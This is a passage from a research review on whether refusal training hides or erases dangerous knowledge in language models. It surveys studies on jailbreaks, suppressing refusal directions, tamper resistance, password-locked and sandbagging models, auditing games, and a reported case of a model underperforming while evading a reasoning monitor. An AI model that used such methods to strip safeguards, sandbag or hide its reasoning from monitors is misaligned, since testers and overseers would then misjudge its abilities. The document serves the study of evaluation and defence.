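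The researchers had added these refusals themselves, on narrow subjects, and a developer's full safety training could do more damage. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they instead triggered Anthropic's own refusals by rewording mathematics problems to mention things like bombs. Jailbreaks then reduced accuracy by up to 26%, but the researchers had no retrained version of the model to show how much of that loss was recoverable.

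*Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026), a study at the AI company Reflection, found a similar split, in which models got worse at producing answers they could still recognise. The researchers stripped the refusals from five models that had learned to refuse questions about film directors and had an added defence meant to mislead the attacker. The stripped models then named the right director for 0% to 46% of questions, compared with 57% to 61% for models without the defence. When given four names to choose from, they still ranked the right one first 94% to 99% of the time. The two tests used different questions, and the researchers had only considered attacks that kept the ranking score above 90%, so the results show that the split exists but not how large it is.

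A high jailbreak tax could still protect a model on a company's servers, where attackers can't retrain it, but that protection is shrinking. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, 2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and measured accuracy on five sets of science questions, mostly biology. The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at maximum length, lost 7.7%. Even when jailbroken, Opus 4.6 did better on every test than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak.

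Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from size in Llama models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. The choice of jailbreaks may explain the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which disguised the request in some kind of code, and weaker models often failed because they could not decode it. A more capable model can decode the request and still have enough capacity to answer it.

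The loss also depended on the task, averaging 21.8% across all the models on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that needed mostly recall. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 lost 40%. Jailbreaks may therefore hurt performance more on complicated projects than on the question sets. But Opus 4.6 lost only 2% on those sets under the strongest automated attack, which got past Anthropic's classifiers at least 92% of the time on each of three protected models. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on lost quality when arguing that a model is safe to release.

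For an open-weight model, the jailbreak tax offers even less comfort, since an attacker can avoid most of it by changing the weights.

### Making refusals harder to remove

Several research groups have tried to build refusals that survive tampering, usually measuring success by how many steps of hostile fine-tuning a safeguard withstands. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that these safeguards are improving but the barriers are still very low. It adds that part of the barrier is the engineering skill an attacker needs, which AI agents can increasingly supply. Durability then depends on how much computing the attacker has to pay for.

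A defence against one kind of tampering may fail against another. Proud and Fram compared ordinary refusal training with a hardened version that prepared the model for edits to its refusal signal. Such edits removed all refusals from the ordinary models, while the hardened models still refused 89% to almost 100% of the time. But when the researchers fine-tuned three models of each kind, all six lost most of their refusals within eight training steps, the smallest amount tested. The hardened models might have lasted slightly longer within those eight steps, but a difference that small would not delay a real attacker.

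Dombrowski and colleagues note that small changes to the fine-tuning settings have defeated earlier safeguards that their designers had described as tamper-resistant. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, no open-weight developer has convincingly demonstrated refusals that an attacker can't remove without ruining the model.

Accidental damage is easier to deal with, because the model's owner wants the refusals back. A hospital or bank that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents may weaken the refusals without noticing. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a repair called SPECTRA, which takes the refusal signal from the original model and adds it to the weights of the fine-tuned one. The change acts mainly on the part of the network that is most active when the model reads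 harmful requests, so harmless requests should be largely unaffected.

The researchers tested the repair on five fine-tuned models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded before and after the repair, first with an automated jailbreak and then for plain requests in the model's own field. The last column shows the change in refusals of harmless requests.

| Fine-tuned model | Jailbreak successes | Harmful requests in its own field | False refusals (points) |
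|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 28.8% → 11.6% | +0.2 |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 17.0% → 6.5% | −0.8 |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 8.5% → 7.1% | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 20.0% → 5.4% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 71.8% → 7.0% | +1.3 |

The repair worked very well on Google's Gemma 2 and unevenly on Llama 2. Two of the other attacks succeeded as often as before on the Llama finance model, and one succeeded slightly more often on the Gemma finance model (10%, up from 8%). The method's main advantage is its low rate of false refusals, which five earlier techniques raised by an average of 7.5 to 94 percentage points. General ability changed little, although the Gemma finance model lost 5 points on one reading test.

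Chhabra and colleagues had to tune the repair separately for each model, and they expect that attackers could adapt to get around it. Both base models are small and several generations old. The main tests used jailbreaks and changes to how the model picks its words, but did not include another round of fine-tuning. The method is therefore useful to an owner who wants a safe model, but it gives no reason to think that the restored refusals would withstand a deliberate attempt to remove them.

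## What refusal training changes inside the model

SPECTRA depends on a refusal signal that researchers can measure inside the network. Similar measurements can help show what refusal training does to a model's knowledge. If the training erased knowledge, the parts of the network that held it should have changed. If it only taught the model to decline, most of the network should work as before, with a small addition that makes the model refuse some requests. The founding studies, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are now old, but later work still builds on them.

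### Activations, layers and directions

A model's weights stay fixed after training, but each request produces new intermediate numbers, called activations. The model keeps a list of these numbers for each token, with 1,024 entries in GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5. The list passes through a series of layers, each of which uses the current values to compute changes and adds those changes to them. After the last layer, the model turns the list into probabilities for the next token.

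A direction is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across the list, like a compass bearing in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions, so that the further an activation lies along a direction, the more strongly it represents the concept. Researchers often look for a concept by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to predict, for example, whether a text is toxic. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but to find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to alter the activations and see whether the output changes.

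### Wrappers and bypasses

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied small models whose skills they knew exactly. They built some from short programs and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, they trained a model to count letters, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned it to count "b". In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more "b" than "a", so the model could answer correctly by counting "a" and adding one.

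Models that had rarely counted "b" before took this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a "wrapper":

new answer = g(f(string))

The old skill was counting "a"s, and fine-tuning added a wrapper that adds one to the count. After gentle fine-tuning, deleting 5 to 15 neurons brought the old skill back, and a probe could still read the number of "a"s from inside the network. The researchers also trained models to write short stories and then fine-tuned them to avoid plot twists. Probes still detected twists, and a little retraining restored the ability to write them faster than training could teach it to a model that had never seen any.

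In the models built from programs, however, fine-tuning with larger adjustments did alter the underlying computation when the model could not use the old count as a shortcut. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a skill, and the amount of damage depends on the training.

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied direct preference optimisation, a method that developers use on real models. It trains a model on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The researchers identified 128 components of GPT-2 medium that promote insults and swearing. They then trained the model on pairs of toxic and harmless text, which cut its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on prompts chosen to provoke toxic text.

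The toxic components had barely changed, but many tiny adjustments in earlier layers had shifted the activations so that they set off these components less often. When the researchers made seven of the components easier to set off, the score went back up to 0.458.

Lee and colleagues found changes spread across the network, while Jain and colleagues found them confined to a few neurons. Lee and colleagues suggest the difference may come from a penalty in preference training that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. The original abilities survived in both studies, but they were very simple. Swearing, for example, requires no expertise, and GPT-2 medium is far too weak to help anyone build a weapon.

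### One direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at refusal itself, in 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They measured a direction by subtracting one average from another:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 5) for harmless ones, r would be (2, 0) because the averages differ only in the first number. The researchers used 128 requests of each kind and repeated the calculation at every layer and at several token positions just after the request. They kept the direction that most strongly controlled refusals on a separate set of requests.

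Suppressing this direction greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests. Strengthening it made the models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The table gives scores on three standard tests, before and after suppression, for the largest model in each family.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
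|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

Scores on knowledge and mathematics tests hardly changed, but TruthfulQA scores fell for every model. TruthfulQA's questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which Arditi and colleagues note are close to the subjects that models refuse.

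Part of that drop came from measuring the direction crudely. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions that control refusals while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Removing these directions lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less, on average, than removing the older kind. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 normally, 52.8 without the older direction and 56.7 without the newer one. So researchers can separate refusal from other abilities better than the first results suggested, though not perfectly.

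### Safety training in the first few words

A model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a complete harmful answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest of the answer, given the opening)

Suppose a model starts to comply with a harmful request 70% of the time, and safety training cuts this to 1% (both numbers are invented). Complete harmful answers become 70 times rarer, even if the model is still just as likely to finish a harmful answer once it has started. But in that case, if something gets the model past its opening, it is as likely to give the rest of the answer as it was before training.

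In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared how the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B predicted each token of harmful answers to 330 requests. In both models, the two versions differed far more on the first few tokens than on later ones.

A reply's opening words also strongly affected the rest of it. The base models gave harmful answers to 68.6% (Llama) and 85.4% (Gemma) of the requests. Starting the reply with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the rates to 2.1% and 1.0%, although these models had received no safety training. When a chat model's reply began with harmful text, the chance of a harmful answer rose from near zero to over 50%.

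Qi and colleagues argue that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response because of the examples and rewards developers use. People who write example answers don't normally start to help and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful continuations that the reward would penalise. Fine-tuning can then remove refusals quickly because it mostly has to change those first few tokens.

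Qi and colleagues made models more robust by training them on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in a staged order suppressed harmful text 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens, averaged over three models. This should make a better safeguard, but a model can give harmful text a low probability throughout an answer and still retain the information in it.

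### Refusals before any chat training

Arditi and colleagues had assumed that models learn to refuse only in fine-tuning. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Base LLMs refuse too* by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models and the matching chat models. On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models refused 90%. Both kinds of model refused only 3% of harmless requests.

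In the two newer models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the same direction controlled refusals before and after chat training. The training seems to have strengthened something already there, which fits the finding that safety training changes little else.

But those base models may not have learned purely from human writing. Their pretraining data could include chatbot output, and Google filtered Gemma 2's data to remove unsafe text. Kissane and colleagues therefore tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It also refused about half of the harmful requests, but with short, blunt statements, and suppressing its refusal direction didn't work. Chat training may have built a partly new mechanism in this case, but LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, which could explain the difference.

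A base model may decline some requests and score below its ability, so testers can't treat it as a version without refusals.

### Several directions and a shared control

Wollschläger and colleagues also found evidence that more than one direction controls refusal. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found regions of directions that controlled refusal, with up to five dimensions. They also found several directions that work independently, meaning that suppressing one doesn't change how strongly the others appear in later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing a few of these together had more effect than suppressing one. However, they searched for every direction using the same target answers, so they may have missed other mechanisms.

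*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) measured a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds ranged from refusing to help with crime to refusing incomplete questions and tasks beyond the model's abilities. Most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Yet strengthening almost any of them had much the same effect on how often the models refused, increasing refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The directions differed in the wording they produced, such as an appeal to the law or a reminder that the model isn't human.

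Joad and colleagues explain this using a tool that breaks activations into simpler features. The different kinds of refusal share a core of features, and each adds some of its own. A direction measured from all 11 kinds together accounted for 70% to 87% of refusals in the three models, more than the direction for any single kind. The single-direction account was therefore too simple, though much of refusal does depend on a shared component.

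A model's internal refusal signal is also active when the model doesn't know the answer. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared the two cases using 213 sets of four contrasting prompts. Refusals from ignorance and for safety shared a direction, and the features specific to each reason emerged mainly in later layers. Testers therefore can't tell from a strong refusal signal alone whether a model is unable or unwilling to answer.

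Further fine-tuning can weaken refusals without destroying the mechanism behind them. Chhabra and colleagues took a medical version of Llama 2 and strengthened either its own refusal direction or the one from the original chat model. Strengthening the original direction cut the success rate of an automated jailbreak from 31% to 4%, while strengthening the medical model's own direction cut it only to 25%. The medical model could still respond to the original refusal signal, even though it no longer produced that signal reliably.

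### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues said they didn't know what their direction meant, and that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Strengthening the harmfulness direction made models interpret harmless requests as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tended to make models refuse without reversing their internal assessment of the request. A model can also refuse a request that it internally represents as harmless.

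The two signals also appear in different places. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues measured harmfulness at the end of the user's instruction and refusal at the tokens between the instruction and the reply. It adds that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

Other jailbreaks may also hide the harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harm and refusal directions before the model starts to answer, and proposes training that ties the two together so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. The effect of a jailbreak may wear off as the answer gets longer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harm inside a model became clearer further into a harmful answer, although they showed up mainly when the researchers inserted the special tokens that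 normally introduce a reply.

Recognising a dangerous request takes much less knowledge than answering it. Most people can tell that a question is about making nerve gas, but very few could answer it. The harmfulness signal is therefore weak evidence that a model has the expertise to do harm.

### Whether the dangerous knowledge is intact

The studies of model internals mainly show where in the model refusal acts. Jain et al. and Lee et al. also tracked the abilities that training was meant to change, but those abilities were counting letters, writing plot twists and swearing. Arditi et al. tested knowledge after suppressing refusals, but only of ordinary school and university subjects.

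The evidence on dangerous subjects comes from the Safety Gap Toolkit, where the same kind of edit hardly changed accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The toolkit reads only the model's preferred letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) supports this method with measurements of the refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions. If asking for a letter suppresses refusal, the score mostly reflects what the model knows. It doesn't show that the model could write correct and complete instructions.

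If a model answers correctly after such an edit, the knowledge survived. Poor answers don't show that the knowledge is gone, because the edit may have damaged the model or, as with LLaMA 1, the researchers may have suppressed the wrong thing.

Refusal training may also preserve some knowledge. A model that must refuse dangerous chemistry questions but answer homework questions has to tell them apart, so the training rewards it for keeping at least a general understanding of chemistry. The training does not reward keeping detailed laboratory knowledge in this way, and much more intensive training might damage that knowledge.

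These studies also tested no model larger than 72 billion parameters, and most of the recent models had fewer than 15 billion. Arditi and colleagues warned that their result might not hold for larger or proprietary models. A developer could repeat the measurements on its own models, but outsiders would need access to the weights.

Barez, Wu and colleagues are similarly cautious in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of this kind of research for AI safety. They urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from finding information inside a network, and list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks. They think it is unclear whether current methods are good enough to catch the serious failures that behavioural tests miss, and they treat the study of internals as one method among many, to use alongside those tests.

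### Models that reason before answering

Most of the models described so far begin their answer immediately. Many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, and some developers train them to apply a safety policy in that reasoning. A refusal can then depend on hundreds of tokens of reasoning, so a mechanism found in the first few words of a chat model's answer may not explain how these newer models refuse.

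*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) tested whether the refusal directions from chat models extend to reasoning models and concluded that refusal in the latter is "not as cleanly localised or easily bypassed". *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) also reports that written reasoning disrupts simple attempts to control refusal through one direction. But it cites experiments in which interfering with the reasoning was enough to override a refusal, so reasoning can strengthen a safeguard and also give attackers a new target.

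Refusal can also fail at the end of a model's reasoning, so a model that seemed about to refuse may still comply. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a probe to predict, at each point in the reasoning, whether the model would refuse. The predicted chance of refusal dropped sharply at the last few tokens, a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning.

These results make it doubtful that a single direction explains refusal in current reasoning models. They are much weaker evidence that these models have lost dangerous knowledge. Retraining removed nearly all refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss, which reasons before it answers, while preserving its scores on general benchmarks. Reasoning about safety may even require dangerous knowledge, since a model has to use some of what it knows about a pathogen to work out why a question about it is dangerous.

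## Experiments on models with a deliberately hidden ability

Testers may remove a model's refusals, try several ways of bringing out its best work, and still get poor answers about virology. Either the model doesn't know much virology or their methods failed to bring out what it knows. They can't tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody knows how well it could do at its best. Some researchers therefore hide an ability in a model themselves. They know how good the ability is, so they can measure how much of it each method recovers.

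Researchers use these models mainly as stand-ins for models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately perform below their ability in a test. Experiments on them also show how far testers can treat a failed attempt to bring out a dangerous skill as evidence that a model lacks it.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do a task well only when the prompt contained a password. They collected good answers from a strong model and poor answers from a much weaker one, then trained a capable model to imitate the good answers when the prompt contained the password and the poor ones otherwise. The model appears weak to anyone without the password, but the researchers can enter it to confirm that the ability is still there.

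The locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak model they imitated usually had 1 billion. The main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code and answering multiple-choice questions. The researchers then tried to unlock the models without the password.

On tasks with long written answers, fine-tuning on one good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 examples were little better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a single-letter answer carries little information. Examples from one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each subject had its own password. Examples from a subject outside the locked set were much less effective.

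The quality of the fine-tuning examples mattered more than their number. Models fine-tuned on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model, did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden ability, however many examples were used. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for weapons and hacking skills after fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier Claude model, so those tests may have understated what Claude 3 could do.

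The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no examples, only a way to recognise correct answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code explanation, as long as the model that the locked model imitated wasn't too weak. It did badly in mathematics, where the imitated model could hardly solve anything. In one version of the method, the locked model wrote 640 answers per round and learned from the best 64. A round contains about 64 correct answers if the model is right one time in ten, but has only a 6% chance of containing any if it is right one time in 10,000, which leaves almost nothing to reward.

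Roger and Greenblatt, writing separately about the paper, called the results a "moderate update" against the idea that models can sandbag successfully on tasks like these when developers take countermeasures.

### Harder locks

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for bringing out hidden abilities in password-locked models and in a tougher kind, called circuit-broken, which also diverts the model's internal activations. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out these abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

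Le and colleagues got better results by changing the activations differently. They found the direction that separated a model's honest answers from its deliberately poor ones, and set the activation along that direction to its honest value. In 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning did. In the model they examined most closely, accuracy stayed low until they had moved the activation about 60% of the way to its honest value, then rose sharply. This could explain why a smaller change had failed.

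On models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, the method recovered 99% and 94% of the lost accuracy in two cases but only 44% in a third. It failed on circuit-broken models, which didn't produce coherent text.

To find the honest value, Le and colleagues had to record the model performing honestly, and they could make it do so by typing the password. Testers of a real model have no password, so they would need a few examples where they could be sure the model was doing its best, and those may be hard to find.

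### The auditing games

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, set up a contest at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the testers did not know this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to decide which ones were sandbagging, and on which tests. The blue team had 160 person-hours to study the models without training them, then 80 more in which it could also train them.

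Two of the models were sandbagging. The red team had trained both from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate an 8-billion-parameter one. Cedar did this on most tests, and Oak only on hacking challenges. Two of the three models that were not sandbagging had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages. The third, Yew, was the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The table shows how confident the blue team was that each model was sandbagging.

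| Model | What it was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with distracting habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, with distracting habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model made to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Coin tosses would get two or three right on average. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy. The team's correct verdict on Oak was partly luck, because it was most suspicious of Oak's results on a reasoning test where Oak was not sandbagging. The percentages probably exaggerate the team's confidence, since the rules required at least 90% confidence to count a sandbagger as caught.

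Reading the transcripts didn't expose Cedar because its mistakes looked like those of a model that was actually weaker. A review like Anthropic's check of Mythos 5 for signs of low effort might well have missed Cedar too. Changing the prompt raised the scores of some honest models more than Cedar's. Probes trained to recognise deception flagged Cedar, but double negatives also triggered them, and the blue team didn't trust them.

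*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) had reported that random changes to the weights often raise a sandbagging model's score. Taylor and colleagues tried adding such changes after the game. At the best noise level, scores rose by an average of 9% on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 4% on tasks where they weren't, too small a difference to identify a sandbagger reliably.

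Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the same test fully unlocked both sandbagging models. The blue team caught Cedar this way, but ran out of time before trying it on the hacking challenges, and so cleared Oak. When the researchers tried it afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, compared with only 13 from the password, so the training had improved Oak as well as unlocking it. It also improved some honest models. For example, Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions.

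These extra gains make fine-tuning an unreliable way to identify sandbagging models, but they matter less to a developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could become. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the test task to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. The training examples have to match the test closely. Training on other tasks improved all of Cedar's scores but did not improve Oak's hacking score.

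The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, much as developers do to make a helpful-only version. Refusals fell almost to zero, but neither sandbagging model improved, and most of their scores dropped. Earlier studies, including *The Elicitation Game*, had recovered hidden abilities this way, perhaps because their training examples were more similar to the tests. A helpful-only model could therefore still score below its ability if something other than refusal limits its performance. A developer can reduce this risk by also fine-tuning the model on a few correct answers to each kind of test question.

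### Models that resist training

Correct answers may be unavailable when a task is open-ended or the model is better at it than its testers. Developers may then use reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to estimate the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could defeat this kind of training by avoiding the rewarded answers.

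Researchers trained versions of Qwen3-14B to underperform on dangerous biology questions and on programming tasks. One version answered the biology questions wrongly, and reinforcement learning raised its accuracy from 25% to over 50%. Another followed a fixed rule unrelated to the questions' content, and it didn't improve at all. A strongly locked programming model passed about 20% of the checks when there were signs of a safety test and 65% otherwise, and reinforcement learning didn't close the gap.

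Fine-tuning on correct examples quickly restored both the biology and programming abilities. A biology model that had resisted reinforcement learning recovered within 10 training steps. The programming model took about 100 steps when trained on good answers from a smaller model. A developer that tries only reinforcement learning could wrongly conclude that a model lacks an ability.

Ryd, Bartsch and colleagues combined fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They trained gpt-oss-120b to sandbag, then tried to recover its ability using only weaker models and a few verified answers. The figures here come from The Decoder's news report on the study, *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models...* When the supervisor was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuning on its answers recovered only 40% of performance in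 mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone nearly always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the supervisor. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%.

This worked only if the model couldn't tell training from real use. A model that could tell them apart could answer correctly during training and go back to sandbagging afterwards, and recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. With ten verified correct answers, recovery reached 83% to 99% through fine-tuning alone. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a small number of correct examples as the most widely adopted method.

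### Deliberate underperformance by GPT-6 Astra

Researchers had to train most of these models to sandbag, but some current models can do it on request. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports telling Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Both models' accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A 15.9-point drop would matter in a real assessment, because Astra passed OpenAI's threshold for finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols by only 12 points.

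OpenAI then checked whether a monitor that read the models' written reasoning could detect the deliberate mistakes. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection, the monitor still detected nearly all of Sol's, but fewer than 11% of Astra's, and none on a software test. When OpenAI told Astra only that it was being monitored, Astra didn't hide its sandbagging. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which has access to more than the reasoning, detected almost none of either model's deliberate mistakes on the multiple-choice questions. OpenAI concludes that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

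OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. They show what Astra can do, but are no evidence that it held back in OpenAI's capability tests. Astra also could not hide the reasoning it needed for long mathematics problems, so the risk may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning, such as many multiple-choice tests. When a model like Astra scores low on such a test, the lack of an alert from the monitors is therefore only weak evidence that the score is genuine.

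### What a failed attempt proves

If a model gives expert answers after training on one example, it must already have had most of the ability. Poor answers are harder to interpret. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that behavioural tests give a lower bound on ability, but no upper bound unless the model cooperates, because a capable model can behave exactly like one that lacks the ability. A failed attempt to elicit an ability is evidence that the model lacks it only to the extent that the method has worked on similar models known to have it.

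Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 models have a dangerous ability, and that testers use a method that finds 90% of planted abilities. The method finds the ability in 450 of the 500 models that have it and misses it in the other 50. It also finds nothing in the 500 models that lack it. So if the method finds nothing in a model from this group, the chance that the model has the ability falls from 50% to 50 in 550, or about 9%.

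Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more general formula, which also allows for false alarms. With odds meaning the chance that the ability is present divided by the chance that it is absent, one failure changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − hit rate) ÷ (1 − false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often the method finds the ability in models that have it. The false-alarm rate is how often the method appears to find the ability in models that lack it, for example because the training taught them the skill. The table applies the formula to invented cases.

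| Chance of the ability beforehand | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 0% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| 50% | 90% | 85% | 40% |
| 90% | 90% | 0% | 47% |

In the third case, the method has the same high hit rate as in the first, but it seems to succeed on almost any model, so a failure is weak evidence about whether the ability is there. Kaur makes the same objection to judging a red team by its attack success rate.

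The last row is probably closest to a leading developer's situation. If the developer's previous model outscored virologists, it should start out fairly sure that the new one can too. If a method that finds 90% of planted abilities then finds no such ability in the new model, the chance that the model has it is still nearly one in two.

Testers learn more by switching to a different method than by repeating one that failed, because whatever made it fail the first time will probably make it fail again. A second failure would lower the first row's 9% to about 1% only if it were independent of the first.

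Nobody has measured a hit rate as precisely as the example assumes. Taylor and colleagues built only four sandbagging models, including two for a practice game. Even if a method unlocked all four, its true hit rate could be as low as 47%, because a method with that rate would still unlock all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05).

### Whether planted locks resemble refusals

A hit rate measured on planted locks applies to real models only if their abilities are hidden in a similar way. Password locks resemble refusals in that developers usually create both by fine-tuning a model that already has the ability, and a little more fine-tuning can undo both. However, a refusal is usually obvious, so testers who see one know that the score may be too low, but they had no such warning with Cedar.

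Some safety training now makes it harder to tell whether a model lacks an ability. OpenAI trains its models to "safely complete" some sensitive requests, which can mean giving only a partial answer. A tester who sees only a vague answer about a laboratory method may not know whether the model left out the details or couldn't provide them.

The internal mechanisms may also differ. Le and colleagues compared sandbagging produced by prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and found that each depended on a different direction in the activations. A correction measured on science questions also worked on dangerous biology questions when the sandbagging on both came from fine-tuning, but a correction measured on prompted sandbagging didn't work on fine-tuned sandbagging. A method that defeats password locks may therefore fail against another kind of suppression, even on the same subject.

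Deliberately hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues had trained their models on good answers as well as poor ones, so the models could probably still produce good answers easily. A real model might have to work out a dangerous answer that it has never practised giving. In a test on very small models, those that had learned to hide the ability from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to recover it as those that had learned to hide it through fine-tuning. On the other hand, Roger and Greenblatt suggest that experiments with hidden abilities could make elicitation look harder than it is for ordinary models, because a model that isn't trying to hide anything may improve on many subjects after good examples in only a few.

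Nikolić and colleagues tested jailbreaks on models they had made refuse harmless questions, already knowing how well the models could answer them. This setup is closer to ordinary refusals than a password lock is. Before a release, a developer could similarly use its own refusal training to suppress a harmless skill, then measure how often its testers recover it. That recovery rate would apply much more directly to the released model than one measured on password-locked models.

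## Attempts to remove the knowledge by unlearning and data filtering

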